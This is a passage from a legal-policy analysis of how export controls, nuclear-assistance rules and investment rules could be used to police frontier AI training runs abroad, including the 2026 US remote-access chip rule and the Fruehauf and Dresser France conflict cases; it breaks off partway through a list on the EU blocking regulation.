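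| Rule | Does it cover the state's own citizen who lives in Abu Dhabi? | Does it cover an Abu Dhabi company that a home company owns? |
|---|---|---|
| EAR section 744.6 (US) | Yes | No |
| 10 CFR Part 810 (US, nuclear) | Yes | Yes, and the parent answers for it as far as it controls it |
| Regulation 2021/821 (EU) | Not if they live only there | No |
| 31 CFR Part 850 (US, investment) | Yes | Indirectly, through duties on the parent |

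Section 744.6 applies to "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* (2024), by the international law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that these companies' foreign branches count and that the section applies even if no American item is involved. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a U.S. person, but the Americans who work for it are.

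The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control what US persons do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, among other things, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Section 744.6 implements this by forbidding US persons to "support" such activities without a licence.

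As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* defines support to include any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the forbidden activity, such as financing, transport, servicing or negotiation. The restrictions on chemical and biological weapons apply worldwide, while those on military intelligence apply to listed countries such as China and Russia. BIS must refuse a licence if the support would make a material contribution to weapons of mass destruction.

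If the United Kingdom adopted a similar rule and added training runs above the limit to the list, the rule would cover a British engineer who launched the run in Abu Dhabi, a British banker who arranged the loan and a British lawyer who negotiated the lease. Each would be liable only if they knew their work might assist such a run, but prosecutors would not have to prove that they carried out the training themselves. The rule would also cover the English lab, but not its Abu Dhabi subsidiary.

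Section 744.6 also restricts Americans who help to make advanced chips in China, but it exempts individuals who work for companies from allied countries. An American employed by a Dutch equipment maker can service a machine in a Chinese chip factory without a US licence, but would need one to do the same work for an Emirati company. The exemption does not apply if a Chinese company owns most of the employer. In effect, Washington leaves the matter to the employer's home state if it trusts that state. Parties to a renunciation could do the same for each other's companies, so that an engineer would not need permission from two governments.

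### The May 2025 guidance on training for Chinese companies

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied these rules to cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence when they help to train models for companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo:

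- supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that will use them for such training;
- turning chips that a cloud company already has over to such training;
- any support, contract, service or employment by a US person that may assist it.

The statement's licence requirement depends on knowledge that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it is not a general ban on training models for Chinese companies. The statement looks stricter than it is because the entries in the list mention only knowledge that the training is for a Chinese company. An American who helped ByteDance train a video recommendation model would not seem to need a licence under the statement.

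However, the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" to avoid the licence requirement. An operator that never asked its customers about their plans would therefore be in a weaker position under the EAR than a host state that never asked its operators would be under *Corfu Channel*.

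WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that the statement, although not a regulation, puts exporters on notice, which can give them the knowledge that triggers a licence requirement. BIS published the statement on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips to most of the world. BIS also reserved the right to put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no American rule. That threat matters most to a company like Nscale, which is British and therefore not a US person, but depends on Nvidia chips.

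It is not entirely clear whether the statement still applies. In April 2026, a policy tracker still listed it as adopted (Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released Policy Statement clarifying export controls* (2025)), and section 744.6 was in force that August. But the remote access rules that Washington issued in November 2026 may have replaced part of the statement. The controls on weapons and military intelligence would apply without the statement, since it only interprets them.

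### Part 810 and American nuclear work abroad

Part 810 of the US Energy Department's regulations is the closest existing model for regulating a lab that trains abroad. The Atomic Energy Act bars anyone subject to American jurisdiction from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material" outside the United States without the energy secretary's authorisation. The term covers plutonium and enriched uranium, whether for bombs or for ordinary reactor fuel.

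Part 810 covers foreign subsidiaries much more clearly than section 744.6 does. The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810*, a side-by-side comparison of the 2015 and 1986 rules, mentions a US company's foreign subsidiary as an example of someone who could be covered. Americans are also responsible for their foreign licensees, contractors and subsidiaries "to the extent that the former have control over the activities of the latter". The department's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) gives a wholly owned, foreign-incorporated subsidiary as an example of a "person" in its own right.

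The controlled activities include enriching uranium, making nuclear fuel, developing reactors, reprocessing spent fuel, and supplying the technology for any of these through documents, training or advice. If an American company shares such technology with a foreign employee in the United States, the Department of Energy treats this as an export to the employee's country, according to its *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*.

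The secretary has given a general authorisation for less sensitive work in approved countries, so a company can start without asking and report within 30 days. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) puts the number of approved destinations at 51, and the list in the eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* includes the UAE and the United Kingdom. Other work needs a specific authorisation, and enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production always need one, even if the customer is in Britain.

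A company that wants a specific authorisation has to name the customer, the site and everyone with a real interest in the project. One of the department's laboratories reviews the technology. The State Department must agree, and it normally asks the foreign government for a written promise about how it will use the technology. The secretary then decides whether the work would be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The process has no fixed deadline, partly because the foreign government may take a long time to reply.

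The United Kingdom could adapt this for AI by forbidding anyone under British jurisdiction to take part in a training run abroad that exceeds the limit, and by making companies responsible for the subsidiaries they control. The English lab would then be responsible for its Abu Dhabi subsidiary, even if it had registered the subsidiary in Luxembourg.

Control is harder to judge when several companies share a project. The Energy Department decides these cases individually and has refused to set a minimum share of the technology below which the rules don't apply. Without a threshold, companies can't plan to stay just under it, but they also have a harder time knowing in advance whether a joint project is covered.

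Part 810 also makes a company responsible for the subsidiaries it controls, but not for its parent. A British version would therefore not make DeepMind Technologies Limited responsible for a training run carried out by its American parent, Alphabet. It would still cover the company's own contribution to the run, and that of its London staff, because they would be taking part directly or indirectly.

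Part 810 does not apply to published information or to fundamental research, which it defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Under the department's guidance, university research paid for by a company is exempt if the university may publish the results, but not if the company can first remove what it regards as trade secrets. A British rule could use the same test to distinguish a researcher in London who publishes a training method from one who passes it privately to colleagues in California. A published method might still help someone exceed the limit, so the exemption protects open science but makes the ban somewhat less effective.

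The penalties and deadlines would need changing. The Department of Energy's 2016 guidance gives the maximum criminal penalty for most wilful violations as ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The department's *Part 810 Conference* lists the maximum civil fine in 2022 as $112,131, about a tenth of one percent of the $100 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP might cost in rented chips. Courts can also order a violator to stop, which would be far more useful than a fine against a lab with a run under way.

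A report within 30 days would come too late for a run that could pass the limit in days. Part 810's special provision for Ukraine is a better precedent because it requires companies to notify the department at least ten days before they start.

### Technical assistance from the European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Article 8 also controls technical assistance, which includes repairs, development, instruction and advice, whether in person, by telephone or online.

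The article applies to assistance given from the EU to a country outside it. It also applies to people and companies resident or established in a member state who give assistance while abroad, or who assist a foreign visitor to the EU. It therefore covers an American who lives in Paris and flies to Dubai for the job, but not a French citizen who lives only in Dubai. EU governments can avoid arguing about a company's nationality because they only have to ask where it is established. But an engineer can escape the rule by moving out of the EU, whereas under section 744.6 an American would also have to give up his citizenship.

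Article 8 is also limited to assistance related to items on the EU's control list that are intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Even then, the provider needs an authorisation only if the national authority has told it so. A provider that already knows about the intended use must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require one. Assistance to some close partners, including the United States and the United Kingdom, is exempt.

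If an EU member state renounced frontier AI, Article 8 would do little to stop its engineers from working on a civilian training run in Abu Dhabi. A member state can adopt stricter national rules on some assistance, but it would probably need a separate law to ban helping with large training runs.

### The duties of an American parent

The US outbound-investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, already uses amounts of computation as legal thresholds. The Treasury issued it in October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It restricts investment by US persons in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI.

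For AI, the main thresholds depend on how much computation a company uses to train a system:

| Training computation | Consequence for a US investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | Must notify the Treasury |
| More than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited |

Some systems for military, intelligence or surveillance use are covered whatever their size. The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, now covers quite small projects, since 35,000 GB300 chips would pass it in about an hour.

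The rule's treatment of foreign subsidiaries is useful for a renunciation. If an American company holds more than half the voting rights in a foreign company, it must take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any investment by that company that would be forbidden to the American parent. To judge whether it has done so, the Treasury looks at measures such as binding agreements, the parent's use of its shareholder rights, staff training and audits. The parent must also notify the Treasury of any investment by the subsidiary that it would have to report if it had made the investment itself.

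This is a form of due diligence for companies, and it uses nearly the same verbs as the Tlatelolco and biological weapons treaties use for states. A British version would require the English lab to take all reasonable steps to stop its Abu Dhabi subsidiary from exceeding the limit. If the run went ahead, a parent that owned the whole subsidiary and paid for its chips could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps. A parent with a 51% stake would have a better excuse, since its partner might control the site.

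The rule also forbids Americans to knowingly direct a foreign company's investment that they could not lawfully make themselves. A senior manager can comply by staying out of the decision. This exception is fair to an American who is outvoted on a foreign board, but in a training ban it would let British managers step aside while their foreign colleagues approved the run.

Part 850 does not restrict training itself. An American company can train a model with 10^27 FLOP in Abu Dhabi without breaking the rule, and so can a Chinese company with no American investors.

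Congress put this kind of control into statute in the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act's investment provisions, known as the COINS Act, extend it to more countries, such as Russia and Iran, and more technologies, such as hypersonic weapons. The Treasury has 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to write new regulations, which may set different thresholds. The existing rule still applies in the meantime.

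### Powers that a government may waive

Export controls impose duties on companies but mostly leave the government free to change its policy. The United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with most of it. In 2026 it allowed G42 to buy chips without a licence, and the energy secretary added Thailand to the Part 810 list. None of these decisions needed another country's consent. The Export Control Reform Act directs the president to impose controls, but this is a duty under American law that other states can't enforce.

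A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has no such freedom. If Germany exempted one of its companies from the ban on chemical weapons, it would break a promise to every other party, and they could demand that it stop. Similarly, a renouncing state could not excuse a training run above the limit by pointing out that its ministers had licensed it.

The contrast is less sharp in nuclear law, where some export controls carry out treaty duties. Article III(2) of the NPT forbids parties to supply certain nuclear materials and equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others make nuclear weapons. Part 810 reflects this, since the secretary can authorise only civilian work and cannot permit anyone to knowingly help with a nuclear explosive device. Security Council resolution 1540 also requires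 all states to control exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction, but leaves much of the detail to them.

The EU regulation binds its member states, and the European Commission could take a government to court for ignoring it. But the duty is owed within the EU, so Malaysia could not complain under the regulation that France had failed to control a French engineer.

No treaty obliges the United States to control AI chips or training, so it is free to keep or drop its rules on them. A renouncing state that relied on those rules would depend on current US policy. It could still copy the structure of Part 810, using the ban on authorising nuclear explosives as the model for runs above the limit. Ministers could license smaller runs abroad and attach conditions, but they would have no power to approve a larger one. If they approved one anyway, the licence would be evidence that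 the state had broken its promise.

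## Can a supplier state decide who trains in another country's data centre?

Until November 2026, American controls on chip sales did not in practice stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. On 19 November the United States set out to close this gap. It now claims a say over who the customers are at any foreign data centre that runs on advanced chips subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whoever owns the building.

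### How the remote access rule works

The new controls are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it is already in force while the agency takes comments until 19 January 2027. It formally replaces the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

The main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved.

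The restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The 22 include China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Nicaragua, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows. Few of them have any prospect of training a frontier model.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the same test for direct sales of chips since November 2023. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the test also covers a Chinese group's subsidiaries outside China. The test is much harder to avoid than the incorporation rule from *Barcelona Traction*. Tencent counts as Chinese even though its parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and so does a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore.

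A company could still try to move its headquarters, as the start-up behind Manus did. BIS therefore expects data centres to check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. It wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The licence requirement still depends on where a company has its headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS seems to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership.

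The licence requirement covers access given "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS interprets "for" broadly. BIS includes access for an unrestricted customer that trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. If a Singaporean start-up rented 1,000 H100 chips to train a model for ByteDance, the data centre's supplier would need a licence. Read literally, the requirement would also apply if the start-up trained the model for itself and later sold it to ByteDance.

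Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt only if the computing power serves no other purpose and someone files a report with BIS.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between sites. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources or balance work between them as a single system. A digital link is enough, so the sites can be far apart. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

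### Chips that are already installed

Section 744.24 also applies to chips that a foreign data centre already has, because a change of use counts as a transfer under the EAR. If a data centre starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the change needs a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase.

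Take Nscale's reported deal to provide Tencent with 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. Each chip has a TPP of about 54,000, so together they come to 324 million, or 27 times the threshold. The rule would work differently at each stage:

- If Nscale has not yet received the chips, the supplier needs a licence to ship them.
- If the chips are in Indonesia and serving another customer, Nscale needs a licence before it gives Tencent access.
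- If Tencent was already using them before 19 November, Nscale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Nscale is British, Tencent is Chinese and the machines are in Indonesia, so the American claim depends on the chips. American police can't enter the building, but the United States can stop Nvidia from selling Nscale the next generation of chips, which Nscale needs. Because the United States can enforce the rule by blocking future sales, the rule is most effective against operators that are still growing.

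The United States also makes suppliers do much of the checking. They must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

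### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Dividing TPP by 16 therefore gives the peak number of 16-bit operations per second, in trillions.

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. With 16-bit numbers, chips at the threshold can together perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If they run continuously at an average of 35% of peak speed, a lab would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 44 days. That average is close to the 34% that Heim and colleagues used for a much larger run. At 50% of peak, training would take 31 days, and at 25% it would take 62. Training with 8-bit numbers could be up to twice as fast.

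| Size of run | Time at the threshold, at 35% of peak |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 44 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Between 14 and 15 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 12 years |

Newer chips change the result somewhat. As few as 223 GB300 chips exceed the threshold, but their TPP reflects very fast arithmetic at low precision. At the training speed assumed earlier for the GB300, 223 chips would need about two months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

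The threshold is therefore low for a rule about frontier AI. A customer just below it could not match the largest recent runs in a practical amount of time, though it could exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap in some draft treaties in about six weeks. Law firms' summaries differ on whether the threshold applies to each restricted company or to all of a data centre's restricted customers together. If it applies to each company, two Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same operator without a licence.

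A site of this size is also hard to detect from outside. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt, but the guidance BIS gave exporters in May 2025 was to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. A government that monitored only power consumption would miss most of the customers the rule covers, which is why BIS relies on operators' records.

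The threshold could be useful to a host state that renounced large training runs. If Malaysia banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, it could require operators to report every customer, of any nationality, with more than 12,000,000 TPP. A smaller customer running its chips at 35% of peak performance would need more than a year to exceed the limit, which would give inspectors time to notice. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, Malaysia would need a reporting threshold of about 75 H100s to keep the same margin, and would have to watch far more customers.

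### Five host countries and an exemption for Americans

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Abu Dhabi owner in the last section who wanted to resell a GB300 to a Malaysian buyer would now normally need a licence even if the buyer had no connection to China.

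Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Their suppliers must instead send BIS monthly reports naming the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor with chips without a licence, while a British or Malaysian operator there needs one for the same chips.

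The exemption removes the licence requirement but not the restrictions on customers. If Microsoft rented 1,000 of its H100s in Johor to ByteDance, section 744.24 would apply to Microsoft as it does to Nscale.

The United States is also pressing the host governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and that they could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. Malaysia could therefore be penalised for failing to enforce a policy it never agreed to. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Malaysian renunciation would need the same information.

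The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them. Section 744.24 therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia, although other American rules may.

### What would make G42 an American company?

The United Arab Emirates has its own rule, and this one tries to influence a company's nationality. It took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* on 14 July. The rule keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE but lifts it for approved recipients:

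- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- eight American companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries;
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April, they will have to apply for approval to keep their status. The regulation itself does not include this condition. Under it, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. As worded, G42 could become a U.S. company in March and still lose its approval in April if BIS did nothing. It could also stay Emirati and keep its approval if BIS issued a notice or granted a new application, which the commerce secretary has to decide within 30 days.

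BIS does not define "U.S. companies". Existing American rules suggest several meanings, and G42 would have to do something different for each:

| Possible meaning | What G42 would have to do |
|---|---|
| Organised under American law, as for a company that is a "U.S. person" | Re-incorporate its holding company in a state such as Delaware |
| Headquarters in the United States | Move its senior management |
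| Ultimate parent with headquarters in the United States | Put an American company at the top of the group |
| Mostly American ownership | Sell a majority of its shares to Americans |

Headquarters is perhaps the most likely meaning, because the same rule describes the eight approved American firms as "U.S.-headquartered". But if a move to Delaware or California were enough, G42 could count as American while Sheikh Tahnoun still controlled it from Abu Dhabi. An ownership test would be harder to satisfy in name only, but it might require Abu Dhabi to give up control of its most important AI company to keep buying chips without a licence.

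The change could greatly weaken a renunciation based on where companies are incorporated. Suppose the UAE had promised to control companies incorporated on its territory. If G42's holding company re-incorporated in Delaware, the promise would no longer cover it when it trained abroad, and its home state would be the United States, which has promised nothing. The UAE would have lost control of its largest AI firm because of a condition set by its chip supplier. A promise to stop runs on Emirati territory would still cover the data centres in Abu Dhabi.

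The approval sets no limit on the size of training runs, but other controls, including the limits on access for Chinese companies, still apply to approved recipients.

### A supplier's rule and a host's promise

Section 744.24 targets particular customers, while a renunciation targets particular training runs. To see how far they overlap, suppose Malaysia has promised that nobody will train above 10^25 FLOP on its territory, and an American company runs a very large data centre in Johor. The operator does not need a licence just because the site is in Malaysia. The table again assumes that the chips are H100s running at 35% of peak speed and that no other restricted company uses the data centre.

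| Customer and use | Licence under section 744.24? | Above Malaysia's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| American lab trains a model on 100,000 chips for 40 days | No | Yes, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Chinese company trains a chatbot on 5,000 chips for 90 days | Yes | Yes, 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chinese company trains a recommender system on 5,000 chips for 90 days | No, if someone files the report | Yes, 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
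| Chinese company runs a finished chatbot on 5,000 chips | Yes | No, it is not training |
| Chinese company trains a model on 700 chips for 18 months | No | Yes, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The American rule helps Malaysia only with the Chinese chatbot. The American lab's run is by far the largest, and the United States has no objection to it. The United States also reviews licence applications case by case, so it could approve the Chinese run too, and Malaysia would still be breaking its promise.

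The American rule is meant to keep computing power from China, not to limit training in Malaysia. A host state that treated American licensing as its own enforcement would therefore be relying on a government with a different aim. The host also wouldn't control the records, because operators and suppliers collect them for BIS.

Washington's aim has also shifted. In January 2026 it agreed to consider, case by case, some sales of advanced chips to China itself. The conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and a requirement that the buyer screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. A Chinese company could therefore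 get a licence to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai while its supplier in Johor was still waiting for a licence to rent it the same chips.

### The dispute over the rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls. It argues that a Chinese company that can't buy a chip should not be able to rent the same computing power, because advanced models could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI in its title, adds that companies must not be able to get around the controls through data centres in third countries.

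The rule's defenders have a good case that the gap is large. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access the "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. If the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's remote access is roughly right, a control on shipments alone misses much of what it is meant to stop. The rule also took effect on the day it was published, in every country that hosts American chips, whereas a treaty would have needed each host's consent.

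Critics mainly question whether BIS had the legal power to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier taken the position that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, so it is awkward for the agency to act as though it already had that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

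BIS answers that it regulates the chips and not the service, since a change of use counts as a transfer. This argument is convincing for new shipments, because a state may refuse to sell a chip for almost any reason, including the buyer's choice of customers. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and now wants to rent to someone else.

It is also disputed whether some past shipments needed a licence. The 2023 rule required one to ship chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this always included data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. A supplier that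 relied on BIS's older advice has reason to feel misled, although the agency may never bring a case.

Companies also complain about the work of complying. Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" for businesses from chip designers to cloud providers. Some of that burden seems unavoidable, because enforcing a rule about customers requires knowing who they are. A renouncing host would have to impose similar checks.

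It is too early to say how well the rule works, and earlier experience is mixed. The headquarters test has applied to direct sales since 2023, but Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports doubts about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. If a supplier state can lose track of who buys its chips, tracking rentals will be even harder.

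### What happens when other countries' chips improve

A supplier state's control lasts only as long as data centres need its chips. The United States is in a strong position because Nvidia leads the market and the foreign direct product rules cover many foreign-made chips. BIS also claims some power over Chinese chips. In May 2025 it advised that certain Huawei AI chips were probably made in breach of American rules, so companies using them anywhere risked breaking the law.

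The November rule also tries to slow the competition by tightening the conditions under which foreign factories may make advanced chips for designers the United States has not approved. The change is aimed mainly at Chinese designers, but Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers will also face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. A country that loses access this way has more reason to look for technology outside American control.

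China already makes some AI chips. *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), by Introl, a company that installs data centre equipment, cites an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. The estimate is second-hand and Introl has a commercial interest, so it is only a rough guide. If it is right, China's output that year would have about three times the TPP of the 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington approved for G42, and most buyers would probably be in China.

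If Chinese chips became good enough and plentiful enough to export, an operator in Johor could fill one hall with Huawei machines for Chinese customers and another with Nvidia machines for everyone else. Washington could still threaten to withhold Nvidia chips from the whole company, but that threat would have little effect on a separate company that bought only Chinese chips. BIS would then know less about large training runs in Malaysia, and so would the Malaysian government if it had relied on American records.

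China would also become a supplier state and could attach conditions to its chips, such as a ban on American customers. An operator using both countries' chips might then have to comply with two lists of banned customers, neither related to a limit on training. Malaysia's own limit would apply unchanged to both kinds of chip, because a FLOP counts the same on a Huawei chip as on an Nvidia one.

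## What happens when host and home states give a company opposite orders?

If each government gave an operator in Johor a list of banned customers, the operator could satisfy both by turning away everyone on either list. It would be in a harder position if one government ordered it to do what the other forbade. *Obligations of international companies* (1993), a report to the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers, distinguishes such direct conflicts from orders that only burden a company, such as an accounting rule.

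In most disputes over training runs, the company could obey both states. If the United States forbade OpenAI to train in Abu Dhabi and the UAE only allowed it, OpenAI could comply with both by not training there. The US Supreme Court reasoned the same way in a 1993 case about British reinsurers, finding no conflict because they could comply with both British and American law. A direct conflict would arise only if the UAE ordered OpenAI to train. Governments have given such orders before, in disputes over truck trailers and a gas pipeline.

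### Trailers for China

Fruehauf-France was a French maker of truck trailers with mostly American shareholders. Another French company, Berliet, ordered trailers from it for export to China at a time when the United States banned all trade with China. When US officials started to investigate, Fruehauf's American management told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to sue.

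The company's French directors, who were in the minority, took the dispute to a French commercial court. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the court found that Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, that cancelling the contract could cost more than five million francs in damages, and that more than 600 people would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. The American directors argued that a court had no right to overrule a majority. The court nonetheless appointed an administrator to run the company and carry out the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision in May 1965.

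By most accounts, the US Treasury then dropped the matter because the American parent no longer controlled the subsidiary. The French courts had relied on French company law, so they did not need to decide whether the United States had jurisdiction over a French company. The remedy also depended on French directors who were willing to sue. DeepMind Technologies Limited has no minority shareholders, so a British government could not count on a similar lawsuit.

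Washington had not given any order directly to Fruehauf-France. Corcoran, in *The Trading With the Enemy Act*, writes that the United States claimed authority over foreign companies under American control but apparently preferred to act against their American shareholders. Directors who lived in the United States also risked prosecution. In December 1969 Washington licensed most non-strategic trade with China by American-controlled foreign companies, but still claimed authority over them.

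### Compressors for the Soviet Union

In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. President Ronald Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped American exports for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments disliked this but did not call it unlawful, because the goods were leaving the United States.

In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, or that made equipment under American licences, even if they had signed their Soviet contracts before the ban. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982) argued that the subsidiaries were European under the incorporation rule from *Barcelona Traction*, and that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". In the Communities' view, the United States was making European companies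 carry out American foreign policy in Europe.

France and Britain gave companies orders that conflicted directly with the American ones. Britain ordered four companies to deliver their turbines, using the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed after a quarrel over American antitrust cases. On 23 August, France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a wholly owned subsidiary of a Texan company. Three days later, workers loaded its compressors onto a ship under close police supervision. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) reports that the US Commerce Department cut the company off from all American exports the same day. The US commerce secretary estimated that such export bans would cost Dresser France and three European companies between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years.

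A Dutch court dealt with the same ban in September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, but then refused to deliver them because of the embargo, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.* The District Court in The Hague ordered it to perform the contract. The judge held that a company organised under Dutch law and doing business in the Netherlands was not American, whoever owned its shares, and that selling geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct or illegal consequences in the United States.

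Dresser did worse in its own country. The Commerce Department official who heard its appeal declined to consider international law, and a federal judge refused to suspend the order despite some doubt that it was lawful. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, before any higher court could rule. He announced an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union, but the French foreign ministry said three hours later that France was not a party to it.

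The dispute therefore ended politically, without settling the legal question. The Dutch judgment bound only the parties to that case, and the United States withdrew the rules without conceding that they were unlawful. The Institut de Droit International report concludes that the American attempt was unreasonable and therefore unlawful, but only because it tried to impose a foreign policy decision on states that had decided otherwise. It adds that a tax or a reporting requirement on Dresser France would not have caused such a conflict. The same reasoning would help defend the tax President Trump has threatened on data centres abroad, since a Gulf host could dislike the tax without having any law that conflicted with it.

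### Laws that forbid obedience

Some states have passed blocking laws, which forbid companies to comply with particular foreign rules. The European Union adopted Regulation 2271/96 in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. It has several parts:

- companies incorporated in the EU, including the subsidiaries of American groups, may not comply with the American laws in its annex;
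- European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws;
- companies can sue to recover losses that the laws cause them;
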